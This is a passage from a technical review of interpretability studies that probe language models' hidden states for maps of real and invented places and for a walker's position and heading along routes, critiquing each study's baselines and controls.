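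The flipped meanings don't have this fault, because they involve just as many turns. They have the opposite weakness, because without obstacles the flipped route is a mirror image of the original, and a head can easily get one from the other. A gap of 1.7 to 5.9 points is therefore stronger evidence than its size suggests. But with the final grids empty, the gap shrank to 0.3 points or less for the two- and three-layer heads. The study gives good evidence that the model represents some of the robot's original state when given the full task, but not of how much it represents.

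With stories about routes, the researcher could make a fairer change of meaning by leaving the turns alone and permuting the distances, so that "forward 1" means two steps, "forward 2" three and "forward 3" one. The walk to the bench would then pass through (0, 3) and (1, 3) and end at (1, 0). If the three distances are equally common, the new routes are as varied as the old ones and contain the same turns, but the old position doesn't determine the new one. A pretrained model would still bias the comparison, because its vectors for number words probably reflect the numbers' true sizes. Training both heads on the input vectors as well would show how much of the gap between the heads comes from this bias.

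### Linear or nonlinear heads

The main argument for linear heads is that they can compute so little. On a route with turns, they can't do the multiplication that dead reckoning requires. Linear heads were also the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, without any tuning. Extra layers can add distinctions that weren't in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's larger head often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, probably because it combined the final "s" with the signs of a proper name. The linear head made this mistake less often.

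Using a linear head doesn't rule out that the head learned the task itself, since the linear head still learned 71.2% of the random tags. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models on 48 sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the head had to identify who leaves. They reported the score of the best linear head across every layer and five combinations of words, which they acknowledge inflates the score. With only 48 sentences, a linear head also has far more weights than examples.

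The argument for nonlinear heads is that the language model is itself nonlinear, so its later layers can use information that no linear head could read. When Hewitt and Liang trained heads to find which word each word in a sentence depends on, the three-layer head got 93.9% right and the simpler bilinear head, which compares pairs of words, got 89.0%. Jin and Rinard's linear head identified the robot's heading only 46.7% of the time after one command, compared with 89.1% for the three-layer head. They argue that changing the meanings of commands makes it safe to use stronger heads, since each head serves as its own control. Their results support this only in part, because the flipped gap is smallest for the strongest head, which can most easily convert one pose into the other.

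A linear head may also fail because its labels use the wrong frame of reference, as on Othello-GPT, where changing the labels worked better than adding a layer. Trying other frames first takes less work than adding capacity and then having to control for it. If a nonlinear head is still needed, about ten intermediate units is a reasonable start. Every baseline must then use a head of the same size, because if a two-layer head on hidden states beats a linear predictor on the text, the whole advantage may come from the second layer.

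## Recovering a landmark map

A head can output the coordinates of Lisbon when the language model has read only the city's name, because the model learned the location in pretraining, its original training on a very large collection of text. A model can also learn the layout of an invented city through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts), or read a description of a room in its prompt. Only a description in the prompt requires the model to build a map while it reads, as in the example of the fountain, the kiosk and the bench. The published evidence is much better for maps learned in training than for maps described in a prompt.

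### Real places

In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract a map of the real world from Llama 2, a family of models now several generations old. They took the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from a database built on Wikipedia, leaving out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. Two more lists covered 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They ran each name through the model on its own, and a linear head predicted its latitude and longitude. On places the head had not trained on, $R^2$ was:

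| Places | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the readout worse. The low scores for New York did not surprise Gurnee and Tegmark, since most places on that list are obscure.

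A high $R^2$ for the whole world doesn't require a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out. Suppose the hidden state records only which country a place is in, using a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$. If these directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, training can find the head

$$W = \sum_c \begin{pmatrix}\text{lat}_c\\ \text{lon}_c\end{pmatrix}u_c^{\top}$$

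which outputs the centre of whichever country the hidden state indicates. Lisbon and Porto would land on the same spot in the middle of Portugal. The layout of the world's countries would then be in the head's weights and not in the model.

They therefore held out whole countries, which increased the errors but left them well below chance. The heads tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the head learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They add that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. For example, a head that has learned what "Iberian" and "Atlantic coast" imply could place Portugal roughly without training on any Portuguese towns. For New York, holding out a whole borough raised their ranking error from 0.262 to 0.433 (guessing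 gives 0.5), so little of the city's layout carried over.

Better evidence for a shared map comes from testing the head on kinds of place left out of its training, such as natural landmarks. In this test, the ranking error for the largest model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The model seems to store the information the head reads in much the same way for lakes as for towns.

Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, which causes the same trouble as a heading angle that jumps at north. *There is a globe in your LLM*, an online post, avoids the jump by fitting a linear head to positions in three dimensions:

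$$(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is latitude and $\lambda$ is longitude. The head read Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70% of its depth, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. On the test places, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between the true and predicted positions was 535 miles. This figure excludes about 7,000 places for which the model could not name the right country.

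Even if the hidden states record only countries, a linear head can convert them into latitude and longitude, points on a sphere or average rainfall, so the result doesn't show that the model itself represents locations on a globe rather than a flat map. The average error of 535 miles is also nearly the length of Great Britain, so it is little evidence of whether the head can place a town within its country.

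De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for geography without training a head on coordinates. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the names of 20,343 towns and other settlements in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. For each entry of the model's internal activations, they tested whether neighbouring places had similar values, using a standard measure from geography called Moran's $I$:

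$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(a_i-\bar a)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value for place $i$, $\bar a$ is the average over all $n$ places, and $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbours and zero for other pairs. $I$ is close to zero when values are scattered at random and rises when neighbours have similar values. Across three layers, 1,841 of 12,288 entries (15%) had a statistically significant $I$ of at least 0.3.

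The prompts probably account for part of this. Each one also named the country, province or state, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens, so towns in the same province were bound to have somewhat similar activations. Some patterns were broader than the names in the prompts. For example, one entry rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts named only towns and provinces.

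They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Over 99% of its 32,768 features were never active. Of the rest, 67, or more than two fifths, had a clear geographical pattern. One was active for southern Italy, another for large cities, and a third for both north-eastern Italy and north-western England. Features like these look more like labels for regions than like coordinates, a possibility that Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out.

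### Rough coordinates from word co-occurrence

In *muddles about models*, Marcus accepts Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejects their interpretation. Dallas and Austin often appear together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Any method that records which words occur together will therefore give nearby cities similar representations, and a head can turn that similarity into rough coordinates. Marcus says this correlation is no substitute for a map. He adds that nobody with a map would put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, as the published plot for Llama 2 does.

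The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because their positions may result from how the head is trained. If a hidden state doesn't settle whether a name belongs to a town in England or one in New England, the prediction that minimises squared error lies in the ocean between them. The argument about co-occurrence is more serious, and researchers can test it with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, fitted so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Because these vectors don't change with the context in which a name appears, whatever a head recovers from them was available from word associations alone.

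*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared one such set of vectors, Word2Vec, with the small language models of the time on 3,527 cities. The score is the fraction by which a head's error falls below that of a head trained on shuffled coordinates. Linear heads scored 0.498 on Word2Vec, 0.555 on the larger version of BERT and 0.364 on GPT-2. With a layer of 100 intermediate units, the head on Word2Vec scored highest, at 0.666, against 0.585 for BERT and 0.424 for GPT-2. None of the heads was accurate, with average errors of about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The Word2Vec heads may have located cities roughly by using the greater similarity between vectors for cities in the same country. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for two cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries.

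Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the largest model in that study was far smaller than Llama 2, but they did not test static vectors on their own data. Barenholtz did, and averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for the world's places, depending on the set of vectors, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2. With a linear head, this method amounts to giving every word a fixed point on the map and placing each name at the average of its words' points. "St. Peter's Basilica", for example, lies between the points for "St.", "Peter's" and "Basilica".

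Much of Llama 2's advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried vectors fitted to whole Wikipedia articles, so that the basilica had a single vector. These matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and closed most of the remaining gap between static vectors and the language models. The article vectors had an easier task, because Barenholtz specified which article each name belonged to, while a language model has to infer that from the words. Llama 2's other advantage was mostly in putting places in the right country. Within countries, every representation ordered places poorly, including those of the language models.

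None of this proves that Llama 2 lacks a map. A text-only model can learn geography only from the way words occur together, so knowing where the information came from doesn't tell us how the model organises it. A commenter on the globe post notes that if word vectors do nearly as well, this could mean either that language models have no world model or that word vectors have a crude one. But a map should give correct positions within a country and in regions where the head had no training examples. The evidence for correct positions within countries is poor, and heads on two language models failed outright on held-out continents. The results still support the weaker claim that hidden states identify a place from its name and hold enough information about it to put it in roughly the right part of the world.

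*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse direction, from coordinates to descriptions. Chu and colleagues used Airbnb hosts' descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London and scored each model's text by its similarity to the real description. For Los Angeles, three recent models without fine-tuning scored 0.405, 0.426 and 0.439, all slightly below the 0.441 for a description picked at random from the training data. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models know little about these cities. That may be too harsh, because a random Airbnb description already has the right style, and one of the models scored higher than the random baseline in London (0.501 against 0.466).

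They then fine-tuned the models on part of each city and tested them on regions left out of training. With coordinates written as ordinary text, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.558 at Los Angeles locations from its training and 0.533 in the new regions. With a continuous code of 144 numbers instead, it scored 0.556 and 0.552. Reusing descriptions from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521, so the fine-tuned model had learned more than the descriptions of nearby locations. It generalised better with the continuous code, which gives nearby locations similar values. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Heads also recovered coordinates more accurately from the fine-tuned models than from the originals, which is expected because the training paired locations with descriptions.

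### An invented city

Invented places avoid the problem of co-occurrence, because no pretraining text mentions them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a city 100 kilometres square, with north–south and east–west roads every kilometre. They scattered 1,024 places over it and named each with a code, such as "p17", which they added to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-0.5B as a new token. They then trained the model on two kinds of text.

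The first kind of description gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates. Xia and colleagues trained the model on 80% of all pairs and tested it on the rest, keeping both directions of a pair in the same set. Its distances were off by 0.11% on average and its bearings by 0.79%. These descriptions link places anywhere in the city, although the paper's title calls them local, and each place appeared in training with about 800 others. A single distance and bearing is enough to locate one place relative to another, so the text contained far more information than a map needs.

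The other kind of text described fastest routes, in sentences such as "Start at p17, go north on r5 for 2 km, then go east on r3 for 10 km." One model was trained on the pairs and then on the routes, and another on the routes alone.

A three-layer head then read the model's last layer. To locate places, it received the hidden state for a place's name alone, and it trained on 90% of the places. To locate the traveller, it received the hidden state at the end of each step of a route that the model had generated. It trained on 20,000 routes, and the 1,000 test routes ended at places that it had not met as endpoints in training. The average errors and the $R^2$ for $x$ and $y$ were:

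| Language model | Places: error | Places: $R^2$ | Current position: error | Current position: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 39.19 km | −0.01, −0.10 | 30.39 km | 0.05, 0.17 |
| Pairs only | 1.18 km | 1.00, 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Routes only | 11.29 km | 0.89, 0.89 | 4.72 km | 0.97, 0.97 |
| Pairs, then routes | 3.54 km | 0.99, 0.99 | 3.01 km | 0.99, 0.99 |

As expected, the untuned model gives no useful information about the places, because it has never encountered their names. Always guessing the city centre would give an error of about 38 km.

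The 1.18 km error after training on pairs is good evidence of a map, although the test was easy. With over 900 training places in the city, a test place is on average about 1.6 km from the nearest training place, so the head could do well by recognising neighbours. But the names have nothing in common as text, so the model must have learned which places are neighbours. Xia and colleagues also compared distances between hidden states with distances between places in the city, without using a head. The rank correlation was 0.91, so the large-scale layout of the hidden states resembles that of the city. A linear head located places with an average error of 4.99 km.

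Linear heads failed at the related task of predicting the distance between two places from their two hidden states. Their $R^2$ was 0.20, compared with nearly 1 for the three-layer head. Distance is the square root of a sum of squares, which a linear head couldn't compute even from perfect coordinates, so this failure isn't evidence against a linear map.

One variant was trained only on questions and answers about pairs, with a loss that counted only the answers. Its distances were even more accurate, off by 0.003%, but the head's error on places was 23.10 km and the rank correlation fell to 0.07. Xia and colleagues suggest that the place names got less training because they did not contribute to the loss. The model gave correct distances for pairs that were not in its training data, so it must have held information about where the places were, but the head did not recover it from the last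 layer's hidden state for the name. A failed readout of a map is therefore weak evidence that the model has no spatial knowledge.

For the traveller's current position, the $R^2$ for $x$ rose from 0.05 in the untuned model to 0.97 in the model trained only on routes. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model keeps track of the traveller's position along the route. However, the model could instead work out the position from the road names. Someone who has just gone 2 km north on r5 has the same $x$ as r5, and their $y$ is that of the previous road plus 2. After the first turn, the last two roads and the last distance are always enough to give the exact position. The model still needs to represent where the roads are, which is a kind of map, but it doesn't have to track the position from the start. Testing it on routes that give directions and distances without naming roads would rule out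 this method.

The head may also have done some of the arithmetic. A linear head's average error for the current position was 18.68 km, compared with 3.01 km for the three-layer head. Both figures appear to be for the model trained on pairs and then routes.

This model could use its knowledge of places to plan routes, but only roughly. Xia and colleagues left 200 places out of every training route, so the model knew them only from the pairs. Its routes between these places began on average 5.33 km from the correct starting point, and none matched the fastest route exactly. A model trained on the routes but not on the pairs started 49.26 km away on average, but it had never seen these places' names.

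The model also handled detours poorly. Xia and colleagues took routes that it had planned correctly, switched one step to a different road and let the model continue. The next road it chose was valid only 11.85% of the time, and it ended up 27 km from its destination on average. It recovered better at junctions where training routes often turned. These failures are compatible with the head's success, because the roads are 1 km apart and a hidden state that locates the traveller to within 3 km is not precise enough to show which roads they can take.

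### A layout described in the prompt

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied layouts that appear only in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from a list of 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They held out a tenth of the objects for testing. A linear head identified the relation almost perfectly from the hidden state of the last token before the full stop at layers 8, 16 and 24.

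The head has one weight vector for each relation, and Tehenan and colleagues treated these vectors as directions in a space inside the model. If that space resembles ordinary space, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "left" should be at right angles to both. They reversed one vector in each pair of opposites and measured how closely it matched the other, with 1 for a perfect match. At layer 24, the match was 0.96 for left and right, 0.45 for above and below, and 0.11 for in front and behind. When they used principal component analysis to keep only the three dimensions in which the vectors differ most, all three matches rose to about 0.98 or higher.

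They tested combinations similarly, by adding the average hidden states for "above" and "right" and comparing the sum with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". Across four such diagonals, the mean cosine similarity was 0.40 in the full hidden states and 0.99 after the reduction.

The reduction makes these results look better than they are. It keeps what distinguishes the vectors and discards most of what they share, which tends to make them look like opposites. It would turn any two vectors of equal length, even random ones, into exact opposites. The effect is weaker with six vectors, but the study needed a comparison with six unrelated words to show how much of the neat geometry comes from the method.

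Tehenan and colleagues also added the reduced directions to the model's hidden states and asked it where the object was. Out of 100 trials per relation, the answer contained the intended relation in all 100 for above, below and left, 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. So most of the directions influence which relation the model names. They did not test whether the rest of the scene changed to match, for example whether a model that now placed a cup to the left of a plate would also place the plate to the right of the cup.

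A one-sentence scene is much simpler than a map. It contains two objects and no distances, and it states the relation that the head has to find, as do the diagonal phrases. A head that read only the input vector of the relation word would do just as well. A map is needed only when the text leaves a relation to be inferred. For example, if a cup is two steps to the left of a plate and a lamp is three steps to the right of the plate, the lamp is five steps to the right of the cup, although no sentence mentions the cup and the lamp together. Recovering such distances from the hidden states, for many objects and in layouts that the head was not trained on, would be evidence that the model builds a map while reading.

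## Recovering position and heading along a route

A model can store a landmark's fixed position once, but the walker's pose (position and heading) changes with every move, and a story made of turns and steps rarely states it. To have the pose available at every stop, a model must compute it by dead reckoning as it reads. A head's ability to recover the pose therefore depends on what a transformer can compute in one pass through the text.

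### Turns first, then moves

Suppose move $i$ covers a distance $d_i$ and follows a turn of $a_i$ (zero if the walker goes straight on). The heading and position are then

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\sum_{j\le i}a_j,\qquad p_t=p_0+\sum_{i\le t}d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

On a plane, the order of the turns doesn't affect the final heading, but it does affect the position, because the direction of each move depends on all the turns before it and none after it. On the walk to the bench, the moves are 2 north, 3 east and 2 south, or (0, 2), (3, 0) and (0, −2), which add up to (3, 0).

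A person would work this out one move at a time, but a transformer can do that only for short routes, because each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results only to the next layer. A model with 32 layers can do about 32 steps in sequence, so if it applied one move per layer, it couldn't track the walker beyond about 32 moves. But the formulas above are sums, and attention can compute sums for all stops in parallel. One layer can add up the turns before each move, a later one can use that total to work out the move's direction, and another can add up the resulting moves. In principle, a few layers are enough for a very long route.

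*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that such shortcuts are common. It considers processes with a fixed number of states in which each input changes the state by a fixed rule. If the process is "solvable", which roughly means that it breaks down into counters and memory cells, some transformer can track it with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. Two layers are enough for a gridworld. The exceptions involve groups such as $S_5$, the set of all rearrangements of five objects, which don't break down in this way.

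Right-angle turns and steps on a plane are solvable, as the two sums show. In space, the order of the turns matters too, and free rotation is not solvable because it includes the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, which form a non-solvable group. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The general construction also needs a network whose width grows very rapidly with the number of states.

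### How transformers track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined what models do learn through training. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order of the objects. They then trained linear heads at every layer to read that order.

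The share of stops with a readable order grew roughly exponentially with depth, whereas it would have grown linearly if the model applied one rearrangement per layer. Exponential growth fits a method that doubles the number of combined rearrangements at each layer. In such a method, the first layer combines neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, the second combines pairs of pairs, and after layer $l$ the hidden state holds the net effect of the last $2^l$. Seven layers are then enough for 100 rearrangements.

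The same method would work for routes. If one stretch has a net turn $\alpha_1$ and a net displacement $v_1$, and the next has $\alpha_2$ and $v_2$, together they give

$$(\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\ \ v_1+R(\alpha_1)\,v_2)$$

For example, "forward 2, turn right, forward 3" takes the walker 2 ahead and 3 to the right, and leaves them facing right. "Turn right, forward 2" takes the walker 2 to the right. If the walker starts at (0, 0) facing north and follows both segments in order, the first leaves them at (3, 2) facing east. The second then takes them 2 south, to (3, 0).

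In a model that worked this way, the hidden state at stop 20 after layer 3 would hold the net effect of the last eight moves, not the absolute pose. A head trained at that layer to output absolute poses would succeed for the first eight stops and then fail, even though the model would compute the correct pose a few layers later. A head that fails on long routes should therefore also be trained at deeper layers, and to predict the change in pose over the last two, four or eight moves.

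Some of the fine-tuned models used parity as a shortcut. Parity is whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps, and a model can compute it by counting, without regard to the order of the swaps. In these models, parity was readable in early layers, well before the final arrangement. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. All the models did well up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly. Those that used the shortcut generally failed at shorter lengths, and their parity stayed correct on longer sequences than their full answers did.

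Routes allow a similar shortcut, which is to count turns and ignore their direction. A walker who starts facing north will face east or west after an odd number of quarter turns, and north or south after an even number. Guessing between the two possible headings is then right 50% of the time on average, so a four-way heading score near 50% is no evidence that the model distinguishes left from right.

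### Pretrained models often don't keep a running state

Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state after every step. Ordinary language models aren't trained to do this, and several recent studies suggest that they behave differently.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of a set of boxes. Linear heads on CodeLlama-13B could read the contents of the queried box at the end of the prompt, after the text had named it. The model did not build up the contents of all the boxes as it processed the text, and the queried box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers either. If routes work the same way, a head that reads the hidden state at the full stop after each move could find nothing, even if the model would still answer "Where is she now?" correctly. A fairer test would add that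 question after each move and read the hidden state at its last token.

Models also struggle to combine steps when they can't write anything down. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base got 296 of 299 right after one rearrangement and 2 of 299 after two. A 27-billion-parameter model got 3 of 100 right after two, and usually answered by repeating the latest rearrangement. When it could write out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100. Two steps are far too few for limits on depth to matter, so these failures reflect the models' default behavior rather than a limit of their architecture.

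Lee's remedy was to combine the rearrangements in ordinary code. A small trained head decoded each one from the frozen 0.8-billion-parameter model, and the code multiplied them together using a lookup table. The result was exact in all 299 test texts, each with 43,687 rearrangements. In a repeat with 299 new texts, one failed because a single misreading at step 278 made all 43,410 states from that point on wrong. With stories about walks, the code would likewise do the dead reckoning.

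The strongest current models can track long sequences if they reason in writing. Lee found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved all five documents in which people swap rooms 1,000 times. Sonnet combined the swaps in its written reasoning, which grew from a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,661 for 1,000. Written reasoning is a problem for pose heads because, once a model has written "now at (3, 2), facing east", a head that reads the next hidden state may simply be copying that text.

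*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by difficulty and helps explain why headings are hard. "She now faces north" simply replaces the old heading, but after "She turns right" a model must compute the new heading from the old one, which puts the problem in a harder class. None of the pretrained models in the benchmark, including closed frontier models, solved that class robustly. Showing transformers the state occasionally during training doesn't seem to be enough. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on code that rearranges variables and prints some of their values along the way, and transformers still failed, while certain recurrent networks succeeded.

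### Networks trained on routes

The most accurate position readouts come from networks trained only on routes. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes three copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) trained on four-by-four grids. The first learned to continue random walks. The second was given a walk that visited all 16 places once and had to write the shortest path between two of them. The third was a copy of the second, trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as context.

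In the random-walk model, a linear head recovered each place's coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93 from layer 8 onwards. Moves were compass directions ("aq EAST px"), so there was no heading to track, and the network could find the displacement from the start by counting direction words. But if walks can start anywhere on the grid, displacement alone gives an $R^2$ of at most 0.5, because the unknown starting place varies as much as the current one. To do better, the network has to use the edges of the grid. For example, a walker three steps east of the start must have begun in the westernmost column. The result is therefore better evidence of a map than one might expect from a task that uses compass directions.

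The shortest-path models had distorted maps. The first model's hidden states were almost the same for places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid, so a head could hardly distinguish them. The model with extra training had a rough grid in its early and middle layers, but the grid collapsed into columns by the last layer.

The paper attributes the difference to exploration versus goal-seeking, but the training differed in other ways too. The random-walk model was given 120 steps and learned to predict the walk. The shortest-path models were given 10 to 50 steps, or a single tour of the 16 places, and their loss covered only the path they generated. Xia and colleagues found that restricting the loss to the answers was enough to make places in their invented city almost unreadable. Training a model to predict the full text of both the walks and the shortest paths would show which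 difference matters.

In *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on scenes of four to six letters scattered over a plane. At each step, the network received the current letter and the displacement to the next letter, which it had to predict. It never received absolute positions. In new scenes, its predictions improved for about 35 steps and then levelled off.

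A linear classifier then used the network's first layer to identify the current position, out of six, with 100% accuracy. This test was easy because all 500 test scenes had the same layout, a pentagon and its centre, with only the letters changed, and every sequence began at the centre. The network's own predictions, made without a trained head, gave stronger evidence. The researchers withheld some displacements for the first 100 steps, and when these later came up, the network predicted the right letter 99.2% of the time. It could have worked out these letters from positions in a shared frame, but not from memorised triples of letter, displacement and letter.

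This network has an advantage over a transformer because its memory passes from step to step, so it can add one displacement at a time for as long as the sequence lasts. Its displacements were also already in world-centred coordinates. The study shows that predicting what comes next can be enough to produce dead reckoning, but it provides little evidence about whether a transformer would learn it or about routes with turns.

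### GPT-OSS-20B on a visible grid

In the study of GPT-OSS-20B, the prompt showed the whole grid at every step, with an "A" in the agent's cell and a "G" at the goal, so the model did not have to track anything. The researchers also tried a version in which fog hid unexplored cells, but dropped it because both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends.

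In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the two-layer head labelled 75.7% of cells correctly on 11-by-11 grids, and the linear head labelled 39.1% correctly. The linear head's design explains at least part of this gap. The study's conference poster gives 74.7% and 31.6% for 11-by-11 grids, and 39.1% for the linear head on 15-by-15 grids. The linear head was slightly better than the two-layer head at predicting the distance to the goal before the model reasoned ($R^2$ of 0.42 against 0.40).

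The two-layer head labelled the agent's true cell correctly in 72% to 100% of grids, depending on their size, but only 12% to 21% of the cells it labelled "agent" actually held the agent. That works out to about five or six "agent" cells per grid, usually clustered around the right one. The researchers interpret this spread as a coarse map in the model. Some of it probably comes from how they trained the head. They repeated examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common, although the agent occupies only one of the 225 cells in a 15-by-15 grid. A head trained this way will label a cell "agent" even when the cell is very unlikely to hold the agent.

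Choosing the single most likely cell avoids this problem. With this method, the head located the agent exactly in 83% of 7-by-7 grids and 40% of 15-by-15 grids. Even on the largest grids, it was off by less than two steps on average, while always guessing the centre would be off by about six. So the hidden state contains the agent's approximate position, which the model could have copied from the "A" in the prompt.

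The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move. The share of agent cells that the head found fell from 85% to 55%, while the share of walls stayed at 68%. Over the same interval, accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Later tokens could still attend to the grid in the prompt, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had lost the map, only that the map was less needed in the hidden states just before the answer.

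### Relations, programs and turns in three languages

The 2026 study by An and colleagues comes closer to route-following. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic, without letting the models write out their reasoning. The first task was to work out the relative position of two objects from a chain of relations. The second was to find the final position after a list of moves, rotations, reflections and changes of scale. The third was to find the final heading after 2 to 10 turns.

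Linear heads on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted relations less accurately in Chinese ($R^2$ of 0.24) and Arabic (0.26) than in English (0.37). They predicted positions slightly more accurately in Chinese (0.46) and Arabic (0.42) than in English (0.40), though the English figure is from the paper's table and its text gives about 0.25. Scores were highest in the middle or later layers and fell sharply towards the end of the network. For headings, $R^2$ was about zero in every model and language.

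An and colleagues conclude that the models partly encode space. A simple tally of words could explain the result for relations just as well. Each text contains 3 to 10 relations, and each relation places a new object next to a randomly chosen earlier one. Only the relations on the chain between the first object and the last affect the answer. Suppose a predictor ignores this and adds up every relation in the text (rights minus lefts, aboves minus belows), then scales down the total. If all directions are equally common and independent, its score is

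$$R^2=\frac{\text{average number of relations on the chain}}{\text{average number of relations in the text}}\approx\frac{2.76}{6.5}\approx 0.42$$

The heads scored 0.37 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.38 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, slightly below the tally. These scores are therefore no evidence that either model computes which relations connect the two objects.

Headings are different, because a linear head can't convert counts of left and right turns into $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An $R^2$ of zero is therefore expected if the hidden states hold the turns but not their total. The models' answers are consistent with this explanation, since both versions of Qwen2.5-7B named the right heading in 23% to 28% of cases, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

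### Viewpoint rotation

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on turns alone. The model reads a description of someone who stands in a room and turns two to five times, each time by 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360° to the left or right. The description includes the object in view after every turn except the last. The model must name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before.

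Yang and colleagues trained linear heads on the hidden state at the line break after each turn. The heads identified the direction and angle of the latest turn with over 99% accuracy at most layers. They were much less accurate on absolute orientation, the sum of the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, accuracy on orientation rose until about layer 20 of 28 and then fell.

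Guessing one of four orientations gives 25% accuracy, which is too low a baseline. At the stop after the first turn, the orientation is the same as that turn, and such stops make up 28% of the data. Two of the five angles also leave the person facing the same way. If the angles are equally common, a head that could identify only the latest turn would score about 51% on orientation, so only accuracy above that would be evidence that a layer encodes the running total.

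A linear head also can't combine the size of a turn with its direction if the model stores the two separately. It needs to combine them because "right by 90°" and "left by 270°" have the same effect. The same difficulty arises with ownership and turn in Othello. Yang and colleagues tried non-linear heads, which scored higher but showed the same rise and fall across layers.

The models became less accurate with more turns, as one would expect if they fail to keep a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 58.0% after two turns to 33.3% after five. Qwen3-VL-32B with written reasoning fell only from 97.9% to 95.8%. The twenty human volunteers made no mistakes.

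### Longer routes and larger grids

A head can fail on long routes because the model has lost track of the walker's position or because the head was never trained on late stops. Lee's experiments include a clear case of the second. With Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, the head made an error in 30 of 299 texts, mostly near the end. Adding training examples from late positions cut the late errors from 30 to 2 per 510,393 rearrangements, with no change to the language model. Heads can also fail at the start of a text. In one test, a head misread the first event in the same way in 21 of 23 texts, and putting three dummy events before it removed the error. A head's failure after 50 moves is evidence that the model has lost track of the walker only if the head was trained on stops well past the fiftieth.

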